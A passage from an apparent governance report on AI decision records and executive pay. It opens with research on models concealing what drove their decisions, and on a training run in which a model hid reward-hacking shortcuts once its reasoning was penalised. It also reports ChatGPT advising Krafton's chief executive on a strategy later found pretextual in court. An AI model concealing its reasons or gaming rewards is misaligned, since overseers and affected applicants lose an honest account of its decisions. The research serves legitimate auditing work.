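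In the experiment closest to a company's own decisions, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (*Biases in the Blind Spot*, 2026) gave seven language models pairs of loan, job and university applications that differed in one detail. They checked whether the decision changed and whether the model cited that detail. In one test, they added a sentence about the applicant's religion to loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion. When the decision changed, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one application and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

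A compliance officer who read only those explanations would have found two sensible discussions of debt. The researchers found the pattern by comparing up to 2,500 pairs, and a careful reading of one file would not have revealed it. They caution that a factor their method detects is a candidate for further audit, not proof of discrimination, because the added wording may have changed more than they intended.

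Other researchers plant a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer C, and check whether a model that switches to C reports that the hint influenced it. In 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. By a simple keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning they wrote before answering but in only 28.6% of their answers. A company that files the answer and discards the reasoning may therefore lose the part of the record more likely to mention what influenced the decision.

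*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a good objection to these hint tests. It argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint had no effect. So a low score does not prove that the rest of the reasoning was invented. This defense is less useful to an insurer or lender, because an explanation that accurately describes the role of debt in a decision but omits the role of religion still hides the factor that matters legally.

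Models also cite factors that did not affect their answers. In tests of AI for clinical decisions, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) checked whether removing a medical concept that a model had cited would affect its answer. Among the reported categories, anatomical concepts affected the answer most often, at only 31.8%, and symptoms least often. The paper recommends treating explanations as "hypotheses about reasoning rather than evidence of reasoning", and an insurer's medical reviewers would do well to follow that advice.

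Some false reasons are easy to catch by checking them against the text the model was given. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small models to choose between several films or people and say what a rejected option lacked. When a model named a specific missing fact, that fact was actually in the text about 32% of the time. Rastogi also added facts that really were missing to see whether the model would change its choice. In one of three runs, this shifted the choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The other results were mixed, so the stated reasons may have had some influence.

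Much of this work used small or older models, and newer ones may give better explanations. But Google found by accident that training can also make explanations worse.

### What happened when Google penalised a model's written reasoning

Models in training sometimes learn shortcuts that earn a reward without doing the task properly. Google's October 2026 safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* described a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty meant to discourage such shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. During the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent.

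The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). It is therefore fairly likely that the penalty caused the increase. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

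An insurer could make the same mistake without training a model from scratch. Suppose its supplier fine-tunes the claims model on feedback from staff, who mark down any explanation that mentions cost. The explanations will soon stop mentioning cost, but cost may still influence which claims the model refuses, and anyone who audits the explanations will think it no longer does.

### A true reason can still mislead the patient

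Some companies use ordinary software with fixed rules to make the decision, and a language model only to write the letter explaining it. This makes it easier to state the reason correctly, but the reason can still be useless to the person who receives the letter.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing but has too much in savings and also owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. A model explained the refusal by citing the savings. That explanation was true, but if the family spent down its savings and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home.

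Across 20 models, Arunkumar V examined 17,859 explanations that fully covered at least one actual reason for a refusal. In 37% of them, the applicant could have changed everything the explanation cited and still failed. The strongest commercial models suggested changes that could work in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons. But when four or more separate reasons applied, most of the tested runs in which a model reasoned before answering fell below 80%.

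Arunkumar V recommends building explanations from the decision rules themselves. An insurer whose software applies fixed rules can have it list every rule a claim failed, store that list in the decision record, and use a language model only to put the list into plain English. This doesn't work for a model that scores a medical file, because such a model has no list of failed rules.

### Which fields do not depend on the model's account

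In the specimen record, only the stated reason depends on the model's description of itself. The model also produced the score of 0.86, but the record only has to show that it did. Software around the model counted the pages and timed the review, the doctor accepted the recommendation, and the appeals team decided the refusal was wrong.

These fields can be wrong too. A doctor might leave a file open over lunch to look thorough, and a badly written log might list every page on file as received by the model. But a reviewer can check these fields against other records, such as the document store or the doctor's other cases that morning, whereas nothing outside the model can confirm its stated reason in a single case.

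Staff can also use these fields to test for a cause. They could run version 3.2 on the specimen's file 20 times with page 52 and 20 times without it, changing nothing else. If it recommends payment in 19 of the runs with the page and one of the runs without it, the missing page is a good explanation for the refusal. One run of each would not be enough, because a language model can give different outputs and explanations for identical inputs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. For the same reason, the company must store the original output, since it cannot count on recreating it later.

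The test also requires version 3.2 to still be available. Suppliers retire old models, so the insurer's contract should require its supplier to keep each version available for testing for as long as patients can appeal or sue.

### Section 220 and the growing weight of board papers

A shareholder who suspects that directors ignored a warning usually starts with a books-and-records request under Section 220. Until 2025 the statute did not define books and records. A shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, and some credible basis for suspicion could inspect the documents essential to that purpose. Judges usually began with minutes and board papers but could allow access to other documents. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder of Palantir, a data analytics company, to inspect emails because Palantir had handled the relevant business informally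 by email.

Delaware's legislature narrowed the right to inspect company records in March 2025, for requests made after 17 February of that year. The statute now lists the records covered, including the charter and bylaws, annual financial statements, the questionnaires that test directors' independence, the minutes of board and committee meetings, and materials that the board or a committee received in connection with an action it took. The list does not include emails, decision records or management's record of warnings, unless someone put them in the board papers.

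There are two exceptions. If a company has no minutes for a meeting, a judge can order it to produce something that serves the same function. A judge can also order the company to produce other specific documents, but only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are essential.

Board papers therefore matter more than they used to. They are most of what a shareholder can see before suing, and a judge deciding whether the case may proceed will look for evidence of oversight in the same papers. In the first Boeing case, the judge inferred that discussions missing from Boeing's documents had never taken place. In the rehabilitation example, a line in the July minutes such as "The committee discussed AI" would be weak evidence of oversight. Two paragraphs recording the rise in successful appeals, the director's question, the page limit and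 the date for the repair would show that the directors had followed up.

The wording of the list leaves a gap. A committee often receives and discusses a report without voting, so a company could argue that the report did not accompany an "action" and refuse to hand it over. Directors who did their job would usually want the judge to read the report, and the company can provide it voluntarily. The company can also insist that everything it hands over becomes part of any later complaint, which stops the shareholder from quoting one alarming page and leaving out the response.

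The amendment also gives managers a reason to keep bad news out of board papers, where shareholders might find it. Leaving it out could delay a lawsuit, but it would deprive directors of the warning, and a board with no reports on a central risk may look like one that never tried to oversee it. Section 220's limits do not apply to regulators or to patients who sue the insurer, and both can demand the decision records. A shareholder whose case survives the early stage can generally obtain relevant emails and logs through discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence.

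### The ChatGPT conversations in the Krafton case

A chief executive's conversations with ChatGPT reached the Delaware Court of Chancery through discovery. The court held a trial in November 2025 and ruled in March 2026. The case was about a contract, not fiduciary duty, but it is a good guide to what happens to informal AI records in a lawsuit.

The facts come from the judge's opinion in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (Will, 2026). Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million, plus up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough. The contract left three of the studio's leaders in control of its operations and allowed Krafton to fire them only for cause. In May 2025 Krafton's finance team forecast that the studio's next game, *Subnautica 2*, would trigger an extra payment of about $192 million.

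Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, felt the company had overpaid and feared looking like a "pushover". On 2 June a senior colleague warned him that firing the three leaders for cause would probably not cancel the payment and might lead to a lawsuit. Kim then turned to ChatGPT, which also responded that the payment would be difficult to cancel. At its suggestion, he set up a task force called Project X. ChatGPT then drafted a strategy in case the two sides could not agree, which included locking the studio out of the online store where it sold its games. Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month.

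On 1 July Krafton dismissed the three leaders, and the only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early. In court, it dropped that reason and argued that two of them had secretly semi-retired and that all three had downloaded company data. Vice Chancellor Lori Will found that the new reasons were pretexts. She reinstated the studio's chief executive, gave the studio more time to earn the payment, and left damages for later.

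Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about cancelling the payment. Will could still describe ChatGPT's answer because Kim had complained about it to a colleague in a workplace chat at the time. Kim had also shared the later strategy with Krafton's head of strategy. It included a recommendation to "log all communications".

The conversations were strong evidence, unlike a claims model's stated reason. Will needed to know what Kim was trying to do, not why ChatGPT gave its advice, and his messages and Krafton's later conduct made that fairly clear. An executive's prompts record the executive's own thinking, often more frankly than an email to a lawyer would.

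They may also have less protection than that email. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that an executive's direct use of an AI tool may not be privileged if it does not involve legal advice from a lawyer, so the other side may be able to obtain the record. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* counts Krafton among a growing number of cases in which chatbot records have been used as evidence against the people who wrote them. If a director asks a chatbot whether the board can ignore a warning about the claims system, that question may well be used as evidence in court.

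### What records cost

The specimen contains part of a patient's medical history, and a store of 20,000 such records would attract hackers. The insurer can reduce the risk by linking each record to the medical file instead of copying from it, though it must then preserve the file exactly as it was on the day of the decision. It should also limit who can open the records. Access matters to doctors too, because the record times their work to the second. If managers use those times to rank doctors, the doctors will learn to leave files open.

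Good records also help the insurer's opponents. A lawyer for one patient could use the 41 matching cases to argue that the insurer had a systematic fault and should have known about it. But without the records, the insurer could not find the other patients or show that its remaining refusals were sound. Deleting the records when trouble appears is the worst choice, because companies generally have to preserve relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit. It is safer to set a deletion schedule in advance and suspend it when a dispute begins.

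Fear of lawsuits can also make records less candid. The appeals team's warning was useful because it said plainly that the new version was missing evidence. If staff think any frank note may become a court exhibit, the next warning may read "some variation observed, will continue to monitor", which nobody could act on. The second Boeing ruling should reassure directors a little, because the judge refused to treat candid reports as proof of disloyalty. It is less reassuring for employees if their managers punish them for reporting bad news. Google's model mentioned its shortcuts less often once it was penalized for mentioning them, and people may well react the same way, particularly if their pay depends on the records.

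Records also take time to review. At five minutes each, 20,000 records would take almost 1,700 hours to read, and most would be unremarkable. A random sample of 400, like the one in the insurer's audit, would take about 33 hours. The insurer's software could check for known kinds of fault without human readers. A nightly comparison of the number of pages on file with the number the model received would have found the page limit in the first days of April.

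## What can a compensation committee reward, withhold or take back?

The shareholder suing Alphabet's leaders over AI training data wants a court to make executives return some of their pay. A board can often recover pay without a lawsuit. Its compensation committee decides what executives may earn and can cut or reclaim pay after an AI system harms customers, but usually only if the pay plans and contracts already give it that power.

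### How executive pay is built

Executives of large companies usually receive a fixed salary, an annual bonus and share awards. The bonus depends mainly on the company's results for the year, and the committee sets a target amount and a maximum. Executives receive the awarded shares over several years, either for staying with the company or for meeting longer-term goals. Some companies also grant options, which let an executive buy shares later at a price set when the options are granted.

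At the clothing company Ralph Lauren, chief executive Patrice Louvet's target pay for fiscal 2026 was 7% salary, 21% bonus and 72% share awards, according to the company's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). His salary was $1.35 million, and his target bonus was $4.05 million, which could double if the company did well. Half of his share awards depend on three-year goals for return on capital and share performance. The other half, about 36% of his target pay, has no performance goals, and he receives it in stages over three years if he stays.

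### From goals to clawbacks

A committee has five main ways to tie pay to an AI system's performance. The table lists them in chronological order, as they would apply to the hypothetical insurer's chief medical officer, who is accountable for refusals of treatment.

| Method | When it takes effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal set in advance | Start of 2026 | 10% of her 2026 bonus depends on how many refusals outside reviewers reverse |
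| Modifier | Early 2027, within limits set a year before | Her bonus rises or falls by up to 10% depending on a scorecard for the claims system |
| Discretionary cut | Early 2027, before the insurer pays the bonus | The committee takes off another 20% for a fault that no goal covered |
| Malus | Until the insurer hands over the shares | The committee cancels shares that it awarded in 2025 and she would have received in 2028 |
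| Clawback | After payment | The fault comes to light in 2028, and she must return part of her 2026 bonus |

A goal can influence what an executive does because she knows about it all year, but the committee can set goals only for problems it foresees. Nobody at the insurer would have set a goal for the number of pages its model received.

A modifier adjusts a bonus that other results have already determined. At the software company Salesforce, the committee could raise or lower bonus funding by 25% for progress on goals that included customers' use of its AI agents. According to Salesforce's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the committee judged that the company had exceeded those goals in fiscal 2026 but left the funding unchanged to balance that success against shareholders' experience. Salesforce's shares had lagged behind the Nasdaq-100 index that year.

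A compensation committee can use its discretion to cut pay after a failure that nobody foresaw. *What Companies Reward*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, points out that discretion is a judgment about results or payouts, not a performance measure, so executives can't predict it and may think it unfair. Ralph Lauren sensibly lets its committee reduce or cancel a bonus under the annual plan but not increase one, so the committee can't make up for missed goals with a larger bonus.

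Malus is much easier to apply than clawback because the company still has the money or shares. An executive facing a clawback may have already spent the bonus and paid tax on it, and if she refuses to return it, the company may have to sue. A committee that expects AI faults to surface slowly should therefore defer more of the bonus.

### What the US clawback rule covers

The main federal clawback rule for listed companies, SEC Rule 10D-1, applies only when a company has to restate its accounts, which means correcting figures it has already published. Stock exchanges put the rule into effect in late 2023. The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2023) sets out its terms:

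- **Trigger:** the company must restate because it materially broke a financial reporting requirement. The rule also covers a smaller past error if correcting it in this year's accounts, or leaving it alone, would make this year's accounts materially wrong.
- **People:** anyone who was an executive officer at any time during the period over which the company measured performance, including those who have left.
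- **Pay:** incentive pay received in the three completed fiscal years before the company had to restate.
- **Amount:** the difference between what the executive received and what the corrected figures would have given her, before tax.

Incentive pay here means pay that depends at least partly on a financial measure, such as profit or the share price. The rule doesn't cover salary or shares that an executive earns just by staying, which together make up about 43% of Louvet's target pay.

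The company must recover the money unless one of three narrow exceptions applies, such as when paying outsiders to help recover it would cost more than the amount at stake. It may not compensate the executive for the loss, and it can lose its stock exchange listing if it fails to follow its policy. The requirement applies even if the executive was not at fault. Cooley PubCo (2022), a law firm's blog, quotes the SEC's view that recovery fits the statute's purpose "regardless of whether the executive officer directly contributed to the error".

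A harmful AI decision alone does not trigger the rule. Suppose the insurer's system wrongly refuses claims from 1,400 people, and the lower payouts raise profit and bonuses. If the insurer owed each person $18,400, the amount owed to the patient in the specimen record, the total would be about $26 million. A large insurer could probably pay that without restating its accounts, so its executives could keep bonuses that the refusals helped them earn.

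The result would be different if the fault were in the insurer's system for estimating unpaid claims and had materially overstated past profits. Suppose the finance chief received a $1.2 million bonus but would have earned only $900,000 on the corrected profit. She would have to repay $300,000 even if she had done everything right. The rule would be harsher on her than on a chief medical officer who had ignored warnings about refused patients.

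An older provision, section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, also applies only when the accounts are wrong. It lets the SEC recover pay from chief executives and chief financial officers when misconduct leads to a restatement.

### What a company's own policy needs

Companies may go further than the rule, and many did so before it existed. In a 2021 passage quoted on Mondaq, the SEC noted that more companies were disclosing that they could recover performance awards after fraud, a restatement or "other reasons". But Ralph Lauren's summary of its clawback policies mentions only restatements. A committee that wants to recover pay after harm to customers should check whether its policy allows that.

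The insurer could adopt a clause like this: "The committee may reduce, cancel or recover incentive pay if an executive caused serious harm to customers or a serious breach of law, or knew or should have known of it and failed to act, whether or not the company restates its accounts."

The words "should have known" matter most because they let the committee cut pay for carelessness, a stricter standard than the duty of loyalty sets. If the clause required deliberate misconduct, the committee could not cut the pay of a manager who closed a valid warning as "normal variation". A clause that covered any harm would let it cut an executive's pay for a defect that a supplier had hidden from her.

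The policy also has to settle some practical matters:

- It should cover the people who run the systems, such as the head of claims, even if they are not executive officers.
- It should cover shares that executives earn by staying, since Rule 10D-1 leaves them out.
- It should last long enough for faults to appear. Appeals and lawsuits over a refused claim can take years.
- It should say who decides, and give the executive a chance to respond before the committee takes her money.
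- Each executive should accept the policy in writing when she receives an award. A policy that the board adopts later may not bind her for pay she has already earned.

State employment law can still limit clawbacks. California, for example, restricts employers from taking back wages they have paid. Companies also often release their claims against an executive when she leaves. The insurer should exclude its clawback rights from any such release, or an executive could avoid repayment by resigning before the audit arrives.

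### Wells Fargo, Microsoft and Qantas

Boards have cut pay over failures that required no restatement, most famously at Wells Fargo. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts that customers never asked for. The bank later estimated that there might have been as many as 3.5 million such accounts. By the time of the settlement it had refunded only about $2.6 million in fees, a trivial sum in its financial statements.

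That month the chief executive, John Stumpf, gave up about $41 million in share awards he had not yet received, and Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch business, gave up about $19 million. In April 2017, after an investigation by the independent directors, the board took back another $28 million from Stumpf and cancelled options worth about $47 million that Tolstedt had not exercised. The two lost roughly $135 million in all, about four-fifths of it through malus, the cancellation of pay that the bank had not yet handed over.

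In their report, the independent directors blamed Stumpf for being slow to investigate and Tolstedt for resisting scrutiny and playing down the problem. Managers had told a board committee in 2015 that the bank had fired 230 employees over sales practices. The directors learned from the 2016 settlement that the true number was about 5,300. If an executive similarly understated an AI system's errors, that would be a good reason to cut her pay, even if she had nothing to do with the errors.

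Microsoft cut pay and also changed the goals that determine it. In 2024 a US government review board found that Microsoft could have prevented a 2023 intrusion in which Chinese hackers read officials' email. That May the company announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. Its president, Brad Smith, then told Congress that security would determine a third of the individual performance part of their bonuses.

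The chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked the board to reduce his 2024 cash bonus to reflect his responsibility for security. The board cut it by about half, to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose 63% to $79.1 million, mostly because of share awards. The bonus cut may have had symbolic value, but a committee that wants a chief executive to feel the financial effect of a failure has to be able to withhold or take back shares.

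The board of Qantas, the Australian airline, cut senior executives' annual bonuses by 15 percentage points after hackers stole data on 5.7 million customers in mid-2025 through a platform that one of its call centres used. The board cited shared accountability. The chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, lost A$250,000, about 4% of the roughly A$6.3 million she received that year.

Cutting the whole team's bonuses is quick, and the board doesn't have to prove who was at fault. It also shows that executives can lose pay when a supplier's system fails, which is useful for companies that buy their AI. But the executive who chose the supplier loses the same share of her bonus as an executive who wasn't involved. None of these failures involved an AI system making decisions, though a committee could use the same powers if one had.

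### Executives with named responsibilities in Britain and Australia

In Britain and Australia, the law requires financial companies to arrange some of this in advance. Britain's Senior Managers Regime began with banks in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in her area, a regulator can act against her personally if it shows that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

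The regulator has already used the regime against a technology executive. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 after finding that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its main supplier properly. An executive who installs a supplier's AI model without checking whether the supplier is ready could face similar criticism.

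British regulators introduced compulsory clawback for banks in 2015, making bonuses recoverable for at least seven years after the award. The triggers included an employee's misbehaviour or material error and a material failure of risk management. None of these requires a bank to restate its accounts, so a bank whose lending model broke the law for two years could have grounds to recover pay even if its accounts were right.

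Australia's Financial Accountability Regime links responsibility and pay more directly. It has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Accountable executives must act with care and take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of certain financial laws. Companies must generally hold back at least 40% of these executives' bonuses and other variable pay for four years. If an executive fails in her duties, the company must reduce her variable pay in proportion to the failure.

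So an Australian insurer's board cannot overlook the matter, as an American one often can. It still decides which steps count as reasonable and how large a cut is proportionate, and a lenient board could choose a very small cut. Both regimes cover only financial companies, so an employer in another industry whose hiring model rejects older applicants would need to write similar terms into its own contracts.

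### How many companies link pay to AI

Few American companies have put AI into their pay plans so far. The main estimates come from Pearl Meyer, a firm that advises boards on pay, which reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements filed in 2026. Pearl Meyer's first article, *AI in Incentive Plans* (2026), published in May, put the number of companies at 50 to 60. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans*, a June version of the same work, counted 58, or 2.3%, which it rounded down to "just 2%". In August, Pearl Meyer's *What AI Incentives Reveal About a Company's Strategy* (2026) counted 65, or 2.6%.

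Only 14% of the 65 companies have an explicit AI measure, which is about nine companies in 2,500. In 57%, AI is part of a broader aim such as modernising the business, and in the other 29% the committee considers it when assessing an executive.

WTW, another consulting firm, found that 8% of a sample of S&P 500 companies used an AI measure, mostly in annual bonuses, according to Corporate Board Member's *The AI Value-Capture Imperative*. This is compatible with Pearl Meyer's figure, because if 8% held for the whole index, about 40 S&P 500 companies would use such a measure, leaving about 25 among the 2,000 or so other companies in Pearl Meyer's review.

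AI goals are usually a small part of pay. In Corporate Board Member's *The AI Compensation Challenge*, Noah Kaplan of the pay consultancy FW Cook says that strategic and individual goals generally determine 20% to 30% of a bonus, and AI is one of several subjects they cover. For a chief executive with Louvet's mix of pay, that share would be 4% to 6% of total target pay. Kaplan thinks most companies use AI goals to signal that AI matters, not to reward particular outcomes.

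All these firms sell pay advice, so they benefit if boards think AI pay goals are urgent and difficult. But their findings don't particularly serve that interest, since the firms report that such goals are rare and Pearl Meyer warns boards not to add one just because it is popular.

### Goals for using AI, earning from it and keeping it safe

Ralph Lauren's plan for fiscal 2026 is a clear example of paying executives for adoption. An AI scorecard replaced the company's citizenship and sustainability goals as the bonus modifier, which could move most top executives' bonuses up or down by 10%. The scorecard had four measures:

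- how many office employees completed a course called "Weaving AI into Timeless Style";
- how many employees worldwide completed information security training, which includes AI;
- whether employees agreed that they had "received adequate training to use AI tools" in their daily work;
- how well supported employees felt overall, according to the annual survey.

The company exceeded all four goals, and the committee approved the full 10% increase. But financial results had already taken bonuses to 197% of target, and the plan capped them at 200%, so the AI scorecard added only three percentage points. In a very good year, the modifier can therefore lower a bonus much more than it can raise it. For Louvet, the increase was worth about $120,000 of an $8.1 million bonus, while the worst possible scorecard result would have cost him at least $400,000.

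Training is reasonable to encourage in a company just starting to use AI, and the security course may prevent some accidents. But the scorecard tracks whether employees finish the two courses, so it would not change if an AI system sent customers the wrong orders.

The chip maker Qorvo also rewarded AI adoption. Exploring and deploying AI tools for productivity counted for 20% of the performance goals in its long-term share plan, according to *AI as a Performance Metric*, which Batish and Gordon wrote for the pay data firm Equilar using examples from 2025 filings. Qorvo measured this goal over one year, perhaps because a good three-year target for AI was hard to set.

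Executives can easily meet such goals without achieving much. Haggerty notes that a deployment goal can reward executives for rolling out tools that employees barely use. WTW describes employees "tokenmaxxing", or using as much AI as possible regardless of what it produces. Some companies responded by limiting how much each employee could spend on AI.

Salesforce pays for commercial results instead. In fiscal 2026 it gave its top executives stock options, with the number depending on yearly recurring revenue from its AI and data products. Revenue of $1.7 billion would earn the target number of options, and $2 billion would earn twice as many. The company reported $2.9 billion, so the executives earned the maximum. But the options have value only if the share price rises above $280.62.

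Revenue is harder to inflate than course completions, but an acquisition can still raise it. The $2.9 billion included $1.1 billion from Informatica, a data company that Salesforce bought during the year. Without Informatica, revenue would have been about $1.8 billion, and the executives would have earned roughly 133% of the target number. Even if the purchase was a good one, most investors would not describe it as customers adopting AI. A committee can avoid this problem by deciding at the start of the year how to treat acquisitions.

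Pearl Meyer also warns that such goals can lead a company to pay executives twice for the same result. Salesforce's AI subscriptions probably also count towards the subscription revenue that helps determine the annual bonus and some of the performance shares.

For fiscal 2027, half of the options measure is the number of tasks that AI agents complete on Salesforce's platform. The company calls these agentic work units and had recorded 2.4 billion by the end of fiscal 2026. The task count shows whether customers use what they bought, which revenue may not show, but it doesn't measure how well the agents do the work. If an insurer used the agents to handle claims, wrongly refusing a claim would presumably count as a completed task, just as correctly paying one would.

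Two other companies set vaguer commercial goals, which a committee could judge to have been met after almost any reasonably good year. Juniper Networks gave a 10% weight to winning "the AI opportunity", which it linked to revenue growth. Recursion Pharmaceuticals gave about 17% to leading "the data and AI revolution" in drug research.

Examples that reward safe use are harder to find, and they tend to be qualitative goals. Pearl Meyer describes one organisation that judges an executive partly on setting guidelines for AI use and managing its risks, and a financial company that includes AI governance among its milestones. Guidelines are a modest achievement, because an executive can publish them without anyone following them. Microsoft's security goal is probably a better model. Microsoft gave security a fixed share of the bonus, separate from growth, so executives could not make up for a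 poor security record by selling more.

### Fewer of these goals may be public

Investors know about these goals because the SEC requires companies to explain how they pay their top executives, usually five or more. On 13 November 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed reducing that number to two in most cases, the chief executive and the finance chief. *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (SEC, 2026) does not list Rule 10D-1 among the rules to be amended, so the clawback duty would continue, although the proposal addresses what companies disclose about clawbacks.

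The proposal is not final. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) advises companies to prepare their 2027 proxy statements under the current rules. If the SEC adopted the changes in 2027, companies whose financial year matches the calendar year would first have to follow them in 2029.

The change would make proxy statements shorter, and many investors agree that the current ones are repetitive. But the executives most likely to have personal goals for an AI system are those who run it, such as a head of claims or a chief technology officer. Under the change, an insurer could give its chief medical officer a large bonus for cutting the cost of claims with AI, and shareholders might never read about it. Companies could still choose to disclose these executives' pay, but they would have to complete all three new pay tables for each one.

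## How could a compensation committee use decision records to judge executives?

When an AI system goes wrong, a compensation committee usually learns about the results through fines, complaints or lost profit. Those results depend partly on the executive's judgment, but also on luck and on other people, such as the supplier, the doctors and the manager who closed the warning in the rehabilitation example. The chief medical officer was accountable for those refusals, but the number of successful appeals doesn't show how much of the fault was hers.

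Decision records, together with management's record of versions and warnings, can show when a warning arrived, who read it and what they did next. A committee could base part of an executive's pay on this evidence. No company appears to do this yet, and none of the pay plans that Haggerty describes uses decision records, but economic theory and some experiments support parts of the proposal.

### What a second signal is worth

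Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The company (the principal) pays an executive (the agent) whose effort it can't observe directly. Effort means anything that helps the company but that the executive would rather not do, such as switching off a profitable system. If the executive's pay depends on results, she bears the risk of events she doesn't control, and the company has to pay her more to accept that risk.

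*Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmström, 1979) shows when extra information improves such a contract. Under its informativeness principle, a new signal is worth using if and only if it provides information about the agent's actions that the existing signals don't.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), illustrates this with burglary insurance. Suppose a homeowner's precautions make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much burglars take once inside. The insurer should then charge her a fixed amount after any break-in, to encourage her to lock up, and cover the rest of the loss however large it is, because the size of the loss gives no further information about her precautions. Similarly, whether a fault that an executive ignored harmed 90 patients or 420 may depend mostly on how many people fell ill.

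Holmström would base an executive's pay on the most informative measure available, even if it includes things she doesn't control, though many managers believe pay should depend only on what she controls. A chief medical officer has no influence over other insurers' appeals, but if theirs also doubled in April, her department probably didn't cause the increase. He also warns against removing all luck from pay. If a company fully protected oil executives' pay from changes in the oil price, for example, they might invest badly.

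A simple case shows how much each signal should count. Suppose the committee sets pay by the formula

w = a + bx + cy

where w is total pay, a is a fixed amount, x is a score for results and y is a score from a review of the records. One more unit of effort raises each score by one unit on average. Chance also moves both scores, independently of each other. The variance, a standard measure of how widely chance scatters a score, is 9 for results and 1 for the record.

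An extra unit of effort raises the executive's pay by b + c, so that sum is the strength of her incentive. Her risk is the variance of her pay, 9b² + c². If the committee wants an incentive of 1, it should choose the b and c that add up to 1 and give the lowest variance. At that point, moving a little weight from one score to the other no longer reduces the variance, so 18b = 2c, or c = 9b. The record's weight, c, is therefore 0.9, and the result's weight, b, is 0.1.

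The best weights are inversely proportional to the variances. The variance of her pay would be 9 if the committee used results alone and 2.5 if it used equal weights. It would be 1 with the record alone and 0.9 with the best weights, so even a very noisy result should get a little weight.

The relative weights change if one score responds to effort more than the other. Banker and Datar (1989) analysed how to combine signals that differ in both sensitivity to effort and precision in *Sensitivity, Precision, and Linear Aggregation of Signals for Performance Evaluation*. In the example, if a unit of effort raised the record score by only half a unit, the record should get four and a half times the weight of the result instead of nine times.

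A committee can only estimate these variances roughly. If two people score the same files separately, their disagreements show how noisy the review is. Averaging their scores halves the variance, provided their errors are unrelated. Results at similar insurers give some idea of how much chance affects the other score.

Measuring performance more precisely isn't always worthwhile. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb show that the gains from precision can shrink towards zero as the incentive problem weakens, which might justify leaving some luck in pay. An executive who would switch off a dangerous system whatever her bonus doesn't need an elaborate review to motivate her. Deciding how a signal should affect pay is also harder than deciding whether it should. *How should performance signals affect contracts?* finds that a good signal need not lower the level of performance at which a manager gets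 paid, so a committee shouldn't assume that a good decision record always justifies a lower target for results.

### Why a record that executives can polish deserves less weight

The nine-to-one calculation assumes that an executive can raise her record score only by doing better work, but she could also raise it by writing better notes.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several tasks, in which pay affects what people attend to as well as how hard they work. One example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure. In the model, rewarding one task becomes less attractive as the other tasks competing for the person's attention become harder to measure.

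Manipulation can be treated as a second task that raises the score and achieves nothing else. Holmström's lecture describes the fake accounts at Wells Fargo this way. Suppose an executive's real work, e, adds e to the company's value, while polishing the record, p, adds nothing. Both raise her score equally, and each costs her half its square. If she earns α for each point of the score, she will choose e = p = α. Together, she and the company gain

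α − α²/2 − α²/2 = α − α²

which is largest when α is ½. If she couldn't polish the record, the best α would be 1. So if polishing is as easy as working, the committee should halve the incentive. If it is harder, the reduction should be smaller.

This is a good reason to rely on entries that the executive can't write herself, such as when someone switched the system off.

Holmström and Milgrom also point out that a company can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by paying less for whatever competes with it. The second approach needs no review of records. If the chief medical officer earns a large bonus for cutting the cost of claims, a good record score will change her behaviour only if it is worth more than that bonus. Reducing the bonus could easily do more for patients than reviewing her files. Holmström and Milgrom's model also supports making one person responsible for each task,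 as the insurer did when it named one executive for each kind of decision.

### How results distort judgments of decisions

People who know how a decision turned out find it hard to judge the decision itself. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) showed this in five studies in which undergraduates judged medical decisions and gambles. The students understood they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had.

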